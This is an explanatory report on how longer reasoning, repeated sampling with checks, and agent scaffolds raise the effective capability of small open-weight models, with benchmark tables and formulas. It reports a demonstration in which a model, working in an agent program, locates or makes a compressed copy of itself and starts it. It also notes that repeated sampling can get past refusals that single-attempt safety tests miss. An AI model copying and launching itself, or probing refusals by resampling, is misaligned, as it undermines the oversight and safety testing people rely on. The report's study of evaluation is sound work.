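# How inference compute and scaffolding raise the capability of small open models

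## What is added to a small open model after its release?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to text. Meta, Alibaba and Google all publish open-weight models that can run on a good laptop. Once users have downloaded copies, the developer cannot recall them.

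Users can run a small open model differently from how its developer tested it. They can let it work longer on a problem, draw many answers and keep the best, or connect it to software that gives it tools and checks its work. Anyone choosing a model for a home computer has reason to know how far these additions can make up for its small size, on which tasks, and how much extra computing they require. This matters more to people who must judge a model's dangers before release, because users make the additions afterwards.

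Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. *Muse Glimmer*, Raj's newspaper guide to the Meta model of that name, explains that a company may publish a model's weights but withhold the training data and much of the training process. A company can instead keep control of the model by selling access through an API, which lets users send requests to the company's own servers.

### Weights, tokens and size

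A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the model uses its weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, so the model can give different answers to the same question.

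Training compute is the computation used to produce a model's weights, and inference compute is the computation used to run the model afterwards. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini* describes a model with 26 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens with a cluster of 512 data-centre processors. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per parameter in use for each training token, and two for each token the finished model handles. The model uses 3 billion parameters at a time, so its training took roughly 1.8 × 10²³ operations, while writing an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹³, or three billion times fewer. The developer trains the model once, and users then decide how much inference compute to use on each answer.

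To some extent, training compute and inference compute can substitute for each other. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) reports a comparison by Thinking Machines Lab, whose Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token. Training a version without the loops took 7.5% less compute, but that version needed 2.4 times as much inference compute to perform equally well. The lab ran these tests on its own design.

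Trinity Mini uses only 3 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its weights are in 128 blocks called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token, alongside one that is always on. All 26 billion parameters still have to be in memory because the next token may need different experts. The memory a model needs therefore depends on its total parameters, while its speed depends on its active parameters, the ones used for a given token. In a dense model, the two numbers are the same. Muse Glimmer is dense, so Raschka thinks, in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, that it is fairer to compare it with Alibaba's dense 27-billion-parameter model than with Alibaba's mixture-of-experts model of about the same total size.

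Multiplying active parameters by the number of tokens also gives a quick estimate of inference compute. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, uses this method, and kv.by's *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini* reports the results for two small models with the same overall score. Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 38% more tokens than Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B but used about 2.8 times less compute. The rounded parameter counts would give a factor nearer 3.6, so the estimate probably includes something else.

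Memory limits which models a private user can run. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 GB. Quantisation shrinks the model by rounding its weights to fewer bits. Meta's model card for the compressed files, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists a 16.8 GB version at roughly four bits per weight. This version fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and Meta reports an average loss of 1.0% across 15 benchmarks. "Small" here means that a model's compressed weights fit on one consumer machine, which in practice allows up to about 40 billion total parameters.

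| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 27 billion | about 14 GB at 4 bits (calculated) |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 29.6 billion | 29.6 billion | 16.8 GB |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines Lab) | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion; 5.4 billion counting loops | about 20 GB |
| Trinity Mini (Arcee AI) | 26 billion | 3 billion | about 13 GB at 4 bits (calculated) |

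Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Allen Institute for AI had published Olmicro, a family of small base models. A base model has learned to continue text but has had little or no further training in following instructions, so its users have to add more than users of an instruction-trained model do.

### One repair, three additions

Suppose a short program counts the days between two dates. It fails two of its ten tests because it treats every fourth year as a leap year, although 1900 was not one and 2100 will not be. A user asks a small model to correct the program. In the simplest case, the model immediately writes a new version, and success depends on whether that single attempt passes all ten tests.

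The first thing a user can add is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. To fix a date-counting bug, for example, it might trace the program through the dates in a failing test, find the count one day too high, identify February 1900 as the likely cause, apply the leap-year rule for century years, and only then write the repair. The model produces each step from the text of the earlier ones, so it does not have to get from the question to the answer all at once. Models trained to work this way are called reasoning models, and most new small models are of this type. Users can set how much these models write. According to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model group, Qwen3.8-27B has three levels of effort, with the highest as the default and an option to turn reasoning off. Muse Glimmer has four levels and no option to turn reasoning off. For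 tasks that involve many steps and tools, Qwen recommends leaving room for as many as 262,144 tokens of reasoning.

In repeated sampling, the user asks for many attempts instead of one long one. The user might send the model the same request twenty times, run the ten tests on each proposed repair, and keep one that passes. If each attempt independently has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, called coverage or pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that repairs the program one time in ten would then produce at least one correct repair in twenty attempts about 88% of the time.

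Coverage only helps a user who can identify a correct answer among the samples. Here the tests serve as the verifier, though an imperfect one, because a repair that hard-codes the right answer for the tested dates also passes. Where no tests exist, a user can take a vote and keep the most frequent answer. Voting works much better for sums with a single numerical answer than for program repair, where two correct solutions seldom match line for line.

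*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) calls these two methods sequential and parallel scaling, and counts the tokens each one uses in two ways. Total tokens are everything the model writes. Sequential tokens are those that have to be written one after another, and they set the shortest possible wait. Twenty repairs of 5,000 tokens each come to 100,000 total tokens but only 5,000 sequential ones, if the hardware can run all twenty at once. A single chain of reasoning with 100,000 tokens has the same total, but the user has to wait for all of them to be written in sequence. The paper compares several methods on mathematics and science questions, using eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, and no method was best in every case.

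A scaffold changes the procedure more than either of these. It is ordinary software around the model that supplies tools, memory, a work loop and checks. Many sources from 2026 call it a harness. The model can only produce text, so the scaffold reads certain pieces of that text as commands and carries them out. For the repair, it opens the project's files, shows the model the relevant ones, applies the change the model proposes, runs the tests, and returns any error message to the model for another try. It stops when the tests pass or when it reaches a limit. Each new attempt can therefore use the error message from the previous one, whereas in repeated sampling the model makes every attempt without information from the others.

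Users do not have to write this software themselves. Meta's card gives set-up instructions for several free agent programs, including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a demonstration of the model working with one such program. Muse Glimmer was given eight written instructions and access to the model library on Hugging Face's website, which hosts most open models. It inspected the computer it was running on, found or made a compressed copy of itself, started that copy and checked that it answered. The article gives no success rate, but the demonstration gives an idea of how much the surrounding software and instructions contribute.

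None of the three additions changes the model's weights, but users can also do so by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on their own examples. This takes more powerful hardware. For Muse Glimmer at full precision, Hugging Face gives a practical minimum of one data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory for a light method that trains a small set of extra weights, and eight such processors for retraining the whole model.

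### Effective capability

How good a model is therefore depends on more than its weights. Effective capability is what a model achieves with a stated level of inference compute, tools and user skill. For a given set of tasks, it is E(W, c, T, s), the share of tasks completed when a user with skill s runs the weights W with compute c and tools T. Releasing the model sets only W, which fine-tuning can still change. A benchmark score measures E for one choice of c, T and s.

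Qwen's own figures show that how much a tool raises a model's score depends on the model's weights. On BabyVision, a test of visual reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B scores 65.7 without "CI" and 85.6 with it. Qwen does not define the abbreviation, which presumably stands for a code interpreter, a tool that lets the model run short programs. An older model, Qwen3.7-Plus, scores almost the same without the tool, 64.7, but reaches only 70.4 with it. On CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, the older model leads by 85.8 to 83.7 without the tool and trails by 85.9 to 90.2 with it. Scores without tools may therefore give no indication of how much each model gains from them.

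Two developers can also get different results from the same weights. OSWorld-Verified measures how well a model operates a desktop computer, and the earlier Qwen3.6-27B scores 63.9 on it in Qwen's model card and 75.6 in Meta's. The scaffold, the settings or a mistake could each explain the gap. An unverified user post, *90.0% on SWE-bench Verified using Qwen3.6-27B-FP8*, claims that score on a well-known test of software repair with unmodified weights and a scaffold the user chose. Meta's table lists 77.2% for the model on the same test.

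User skill is the hardest of the four quantities to measure, but a mistake in setup can visibly lower a model's score. Meta warns that the program serving the model divides its context, the amount of text it can hold at once, among the requests it handles in parallel. With a context of 131,072 tokens and four parallel requests, each gets 32,768. Muse Glimmer reasons at length, and when it runs out of context it returns no answer and no error message, which an automatic test marks as wrong. A careless evaluator would publish a low score and have nothing in the records to explain it. Unless a model has seen the test questions in training, its score is better read as a minimum for what the weights can do than as a maximum.

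In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model. Inference gain comes from using more computation at run time, whether on one long chain of reasoning or on many samples. Systems gain comes from enhancements such as tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers could not get, such as classified data or an unpublished list of software flaws. They argue that rules centred on the model become somewhat less effective as these gains grow.

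Real systems combine these gains. In the repair of the date program, drawing twenty attempts is inference gain, but running the tests to choose among them relies on a tool, so it counts as systems gain. Without the tests, much of the benefit of the twenty attempts would be lost. The boundary with training is also blurred. Goemans and colleagues note that extra computation at run time did little for earlier models, and that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, made later models much better at using it. Some of the improvement that seems to come from a user's additions therefore comes from an ability the developer had already trained into the weights.

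Only the few who hold such assets can achieve asset gain, so most users of a small model have to rely on the other two kinds. Their resources still vary widely, from a single laptop to a rack of servers. Goemans and colleagues observe that developers increasingly ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" rather than what a model can do in the abstract. In the notation above, this means fixing c, T and s and adding a deadline before asking for E.

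## How much does longer reasoning add to a small model?

Longer reasoning is the easiest thing for a user to add, because it needs no tests or extra software. Training a small model to reason at length can raise its score on competition mathematics by a factor of two or more. On simple factual questions, extra reasoning adds almost nothing and can produce more wrong answers.

### Why written steps help

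A language model computes each new token by passing information through a fixed number of layers in order. This limits how many operations that depend on one another it can do for a single token. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit, because the model adds each token of reasoning to its text and then starts again from the first layer.

Suppose someone shuffles five cups repeatedly, and a model has to work out the final order from a list of the shuffles. If the model answers immediately, it has to combine the whole list in one pass, which gets harder as the list grows. Writing down the new order after each shuffle lets it apply one shuffle at a time, with the text serving as working memory. When the model computes a later token, each layer can use what the layers below it worked out for earlier tokens, but the top layer's result can reach the bottom layer only as written text.

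Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the mathematics, that models which write intermediate steps are strictly more powerful than models which do not. The size of the advantage depends on the number of steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a model with a fixed number of layers that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. Without the steps, it can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. They also trained small networks on several such tasks, including a version of the cup problem, and found that a few layers were enough when the networks wrote out steps, while networks that didn't needed a great many layers or failed.

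Small models usually have fewer layers than large ones, so in principle they have more to gain from longer reasoning. But these proofs only show that suitable weights exist. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) points out that they do not show that a model can learn to use the reasoning steps well.

### How small models learned to reason at length

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way to teach longer reasoning. It uses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a single numerical result or code with tests. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and each answer earns a reward r for being correct and following the required format. Each answer is then scored as A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training makes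 answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then A is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The reward did not depend on length, but the answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. DeepSeek's large model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school contest with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

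The same training worked less well on small models. In DeepSeek's early runs with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the answers got longer, but the models began to repeat themselves and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. This may be partly because a weak model solves few hard problems and so gets few rewards to learn from. Size was not the only factor, since another run on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for the ordinary version of that model.

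DeepSeek did better with distillation, which means training small models to imitate a large one. It fine-tuned them on 800,000 examples generated with R1, its finished reasoning model, and used no reinforcement learning on them. The distilled models scored 28.9% on AIME at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. The smallest learned a good deal of R1's mathematics but much less of its science. It scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, where guessing would average 25%.

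In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer examples. They collected 59,029 questions, removed those that either of two ordinary Qwen models could solve, and chose 1,000 from 50 subject areas. A Google model supplied the reasoning. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre processors, or about seven processor-hours. Picking 1,000 examples at random, or only the longest, lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average, while using all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000.

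The models below all come from versions of Qwen2.5-32B, so the differences between them come mainly from what developers and users added later.

| Model | Added reasoning | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| s1-32B, made to continue | 1,000 examples | 56.7% | 59.6% |
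| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 62.1% |

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as evidence that the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained weights. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of s1's 1,000 training solutions correct, so the model must have learned largely from the form of the reasoning, which supports this view. But DeepSeek's distilled model scores 22.6 points higher on AIME than s1 does before s1 is made to continue reasoning, so the 1,000 examples did not draw out all of that ability. Some of the gap may be due to the two models' different teachers.

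Developers have since trained single models to answer either directly or after explicit reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the Korean company LG did this with its EXAONE-4.0 models, one of which has only 1.2 billion parameters.

### Cutting reasoning short and making it continue

The result in the fourth row of the table comes from a technique that Muennighoff and colleagues call budget forcing. A reasoning model writes a special marker when it finishes reasoning. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts this marker early. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work. In one example, s1 counts two r's in "raspberry" and starts to end its reasoning, but the software makes it continue and it finds the third.

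Blocking the model's end-of-thinking marker, so that it kept reasoning, raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more correct answers out of 30. The gains had flattened out by the sixth time the marker was blocked, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the length of the reasoning. To find the source of this rise, Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, separately tested the effects of training on long examples, cutting reasoning short and adding "Wait". All four models lost accuracy as Wu lowered the limit on their output, including two with no training on long examples. Most of the rise therefore reflects what happens when a model has to answer before it has finished reasoning, and provides little evidence about whether the model would gain from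 reasoning for longer than it normally does.

Adding "Wait" had much weaker effects. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model stayed at 77.8% after one and two rounds, and about 98% of its answers did not change. The ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 13.3% to 15.6%. With s1, accuracy was fairly steady for the first four rounds, then fluctuated as the model kept changing its answer to one problem. A user who does not know the right answer cannot tell when to stop.

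Wu's single-author study used only the 30 AIME problems, so small differences between these numbers mean little. The starting score of 13.3% is half the 26.7% in the table for the same weights, presumably because the prompts and settings differed. Training on long examples nearly doubled s1's score, so Wu's finding that it makes no difference applies only to the shape of the curve. Users can benefit from giving a reasoning model enough tokens to finish, but can expect little gain from making it continue past that point.

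### When longer reasoning goes wrong

Even when no one sets the length of a model's reasoning, its longer answers are often worse. Agarwal and colleagues generated over thirty billion tokens to compare short and long reasoning. They split each model's attempts at its median length, split the problems into easy and hard, and counted only problems with both short and long attempts. Their abstract gives a lower limit of 7 billion parameters, but the smallest models in their results are four with 32 billion. The accuracies for these four are as follows.

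| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92% | 62% | 33% | 34% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| DAPO-32B | 80% | 54% | 5% | 5% |

All four models did better with short reasoning on easy problems, but only Qwen3-32B clearly did better with long reasoning on hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the reinforcement learning method, because one common method has a known length bias. The distilled model fits this explanation poorly. They class it with the models that benefit from longer reasoning on hard problems, based on a difference of one percentage point, but it learned from R1, which they place in the other group.

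Long reasoning can be a result of mistakes as well as a cause of them, because a model that has gone wrong may keep checking and restarting. This table is therefore not enough reason for a user to cut reasoning short on easy problems.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, because they measured length in two ways. In one, they asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the other, they did not specify a length, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. In one of their tasks, the model has an apple and an orange and must give the number of fruits, which is always two, despite irrelevant mathematics in the question.

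When Qwen3-32B set its own length, its longer answers to these questions were less accurate, but its accuracy rose when the researchers asked for more reasoning. With five distractions in the question, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, fell from 70% accuracy on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but showed no such fall when the researchers controlled the length. For these two models, longer answers look more like a result of confusion than a cause of it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got worse under both methods, so longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy directly. In the transcripts, models tried to use every piece of information in the question, including the irrelevant parts.

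Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out failures, and they found no similar decline on standard arithmetic tests. Later work suggests that better training can prevent at least some of the decline. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an untrained audio model's performance collapsed as its reasoning grew longer, but when training rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length. However, the best version reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, which is short for a text model.

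### Facts the model never stored

Reasoning can work out a consequence of what a model knows, but it cannot recover a stranger's birthday that was never in the training data. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, put this as an inequality. Let A be the right answer to a question c, p the trained model and R the final response. Then

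I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; p | c),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The response cannot contain more information about the answer than the weights do, whether the extra computation goes into one long chain or many samples. If there are m equally likely answers, the chance of error is at least 1 − (I(A; p | c) + log 2) / log m. For a birthday that the model has no information about, m is 365 and the error rate is at least 88%. Blind guessing would be wrong more than 99% of the time, so the bound is loose, but no amount of reasoning gets below it.

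Zhao and colleagues also tested 14 models on factual questions without access to outside sources, telling most of them to answer only if they were sure. Five were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and another was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Most gained little or nothing from longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, and its share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points. In 95% of the new errors, the model had declined to answer at low effort. In one transcript, it goes from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of the year, inventing supporting details as it reasons. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters made fewer errors with longer reasoning, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

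Reasoning can still help with factual questions. Zhao and colleagues note that turning it on can improve results compared with leaving it off, and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort on a test that combines several facts in each question. The model may have stored the facts an answer needs but combine them only when it reasons for longer. But a small model has fewer weights in which to store facts, so it is more likely to be missing some of them.

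Longer reasoning helps more when a model has a search tool, because search brings in new information. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini, a closed model, on questions that require hard-to-find evidence. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

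## How do repeated sampling and checking raise a weak model's success rate?

A model that usually fails at a problem may still solve it occasionally, so a user who samples enough answers will probably get a correct one. The user then has to identify it. On tasks with an exact check, sampling can multiply a weak model's success rate. Without such a check, the gains usually stop within about a hundred samples, and on open-ended writing they are close to zero.

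### How coverage grows

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so coverage, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.05 and k = 50, coverage is about 92%. When p is small, reaching 95% coverage takes about 3/p attempts, which is 60 for p = 0.05 and 3,000 for p = 0.001.

A benchmark score averages coverage over many problems, and this average rises more slowly with repeated attempts when some problems are harder for the model than others. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts on a set of 100 problems. If its success rate is 5% on every problem, it will solve about 92 of them with fifty attempts at each. If its success rate is 50% on ten problems and zero on the other ninety, the single-attempt score is the same, but coverage levels off at 10% after a few attempts.

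Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with k, but the average failure rate across problems falls only as a power of k, because many problems have tiny success rates. If the share of problems with a success rate below p shrinks like p^b near zero, the share still unsolved after k attempts shrinks like k^(−b). With b = 0.3, halving the failures takes ten times as many samples. The same pattern holds for repeated attempts to get past a model's refusals, so a safety test that draws one answer per question can miss many harmful answers that more attempts would produce.

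Researchers estimate coverage from a limited number of samples. For each problem, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of k sampled answers that contain at least one right answer. If one of 20 answers is right, the estimate for k = 10 is 50%, because half of the groups include that answer. Putting p = 1/20 into the simple formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives only 40%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

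### What thousands of samples can find

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on mathematics, formal proofs and programming with up to 10,000 answers per problem. They also tested models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, with up to 250 attempts per repair.

| Model | Task | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | competition programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
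| Pythia-160M | competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| Pythia, eight sizes up to 12 billion parameters | competition programming | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

The 56% on software repair beat the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%, but this DeepSeek model is far too large for a home computer. Sampling can only bring out abilities that the weights already contain. The Pythia models, for example, solved no programming problems, probably because their training data contained little code.

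The mathematics result for Pythia-160M needs more caution because Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the 10,000 final answers was correct, and many of these answers are small whole numbers that a model can hit by luck. They found sound reasoning behind over 90% of the 105 correct answers they checked on school mathematics problems, but those answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much stronger model.

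The software result has a different weakness. Brown and colleagues selected successful repairs with the benchmark's own grading tests, but someone with a new bug seldom has tests that can show whether a repair is correct. The tests also gave inconsistent results on the same code for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, although leaving these problems out made little difference. In the programming contests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected some solutions listed as correct.

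Within a model family, raising coverage from one given level to another meant multiplying the number of samples by roughly the same factor at every model size. A weaker model's coverage therefore follows much the same curve, but the model needs more samples to reach each level. Whether those extra samples use less compute than one answer from a larger model depends on the task.

### Choosing by vote or by score

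For formal proofs, a proof checker can identify the right answers because it never accepts an invalid proof. Most mathematics problems have no such tool. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The accuracy of their best method for choosing an answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

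Majority voting, one of these methods, returns the most frequent final answer. It works only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes over many different values, the right answer wins the vote after a few dozen samples, even though most of the samples are wrong. If the right answer comes up 5% of the time and one mistake comes up 20% of the time, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

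The other methods relied on a reward model, a model trained to score answers. In best-of-N sampling, the user draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, point out that this succeeds only if the best-scoring right answer outscores every wrong one. With many samples, the outcome depends on the highest scores among the right and wrong answers and hardly at all on the average scores.

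Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest of n scores is then roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, best-of-N improves at first and later gets worse. The two maxima meet at about

n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)].

If right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.4, n* is about 23. Reducing the standard deviation for wrong answers to 1.2 raises n* to about 270,000, so whether large samples help can depend on a small difference in the reward model. The formula also doesn't account for a weak model producing many more wrong answers than right ones, which lowers the turning point.

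Even when right answers are eventually selected, the remaining errors shrink much more slowly than with a perfect check. For bell-shaped scores, they fall roughly as a power of n instead of exponentially. Yano and colleagues report that synthetic data and real reward-model scores agree with the theory. They also propose an early-stopping method that fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes the higher one represents the right answers. A user can't confirm that assumption without knowing which answers are right.

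A model's own confidence can replace the reward model, but it fails in much the way this theory predicts. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, measured confidence by how strongly the model's probabilities concentrated on a few tokens as it wrote. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is several times larger than the small models considered here, on a programming benchmark. Its right answers had higher average confidence than its wrong ones. But on problems it solved less than 20% of the time, wrong answers averaged 9.03 and right ones 8.79, and the wrong answers also had a long tail of very high values. The most confident answer to these problems therefore tends to be wrong. Kong and colleagues raised accuracy on the whole benchmark from 65.7% to 69.7% by rewarding high confidence at the end of the reasoning and penalising it at the start.

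Most of the benefit of choosing by score comes early in sampling. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 collections of scored answers and found that the median accuracy curve came within about three percentage points of its best value by the tenth sample. At 64 samples, about three quarters of the variation in whether the chosen answer was right was between questions, and the rest was between repeated draws on the same question. On many questions, the method had settled on an answer that was reliably right or reliably wrong, so drawing more samples will usually lead to the same choice.

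### When a check accepts wrong answers

Software tests accept or reject each answer separately, so a user can keep drawing until one passes. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time, and a test accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 500 are right and pass, and 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones also pass. Only about 51% of the accepted answers are correct. In general, the share is

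p / (p + (1 − p)f),

where f is the chance that the test accepts a wrong answer.

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. With 50 attempts, coverage is 92% and the chance that at least one answer passes is over 99%, but the first answer that passes still has a 51% chance of being right. Lowering f to 1% raises this chance to 84%. A stronger model that is right half the time would reach 95% with the original test.

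Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), measured this effect on short Python tasks. They used two benchmarks that have few tests per task but also exist in versions with many more. They chose answers using the original tests, then used the extended tests to check whether those answers were correct. In one task, for example, a program has to keep only the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

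Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For some of these models, the solutions that passed were correct less often than a single answer from GPT-4o, a leading closed model at the time. Such a model cannot match GPT-4o's accuracy by sampling against those tests, even with unlimited compute.

The share of false passes also rose as the researchers allowed more attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the last. This happens because a model solves the easy problems in its first few tries, leaving the hard ones, where a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong.

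To see how many attempts were worth making, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown, even ignoring the computation used. With a large enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. For some models, false passes rose slowly, and these models gained from many more attempts when the penalty was small.

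Most of the effect came from the tasks with the poorest tests. The ceiling therefore depends partly on the tests, and a user can raise it by writing better ones. Stroebl and colleagues did not study tests written by a language model, though users would often have to rely on them.

### Better checks, and small models as checkers

Where no tests exist, another language model can act as a judge. The judge is commonly asked to score each answer from 1 to 5, but two answers often get the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found such ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, a judge that gives 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5 produces 4.4. The method also uses a finer scale, repeats each judgement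 and asks about several aspects of the work separately.

In one case, the judge compared a successful and a failed attempt to speed up a database query. On a five-point scale, it preferred the successful attempt in 12 of 100 trials and tied in the other 88. With averaging on a 20-point scale, it was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. Settling the ties by coin toss would have given about 56 right choices, so the improvement is smaller than the rise from 12 to 77 suggests.

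With five attempts per task, the method raised GPT-5.5's score on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect selection would have scored 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, the method chose among one attempt from each of three models and scored 78.2%. The three models averaged 76.1%, and perfect selection would have scored 84.4%. The judge achieved about 38% of the possible gain in the first test and 25% in the second.

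These answers came from large models, and the judge was Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method also worked with Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a home machine. In a test of which of two robot videos showed more progress, Qwen3.6 chose correctly 87.4% of the time with this method, compared with 70.8% as an ordinary judge. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the token probabilities this method needs.

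Much smaller models have trouble checking even simple work. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked Llama models to check sums of three-digit numbers. The 1-billion-parameter model got much worse as the sums grew longer, while the 3-billion-parameter model stayed accurate. Most of the difference disappeared when the smaller model could write and run a program to do the sum.

Kang and colleagues check a small model's answers in two stages. The model first writes code that repeats the calculations in each candidate answer, and the software discards the answers that fail. A reward model then scores the rest. With up to 64 samples per problem, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored higher on a set of 500 mathematics problems than a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that answered each problem once.

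The small checkers had learned from larger models, so building the system depended on larger models too. The filter can't recover a right answer it has wrongly discarded, and results got worse on geometry and on the hardest problems. In the version where the reward model wrote out its reasoning, each solution took about 570 tokens to write and about 5,000 more to check in two stages.

### When the samples hardly differ

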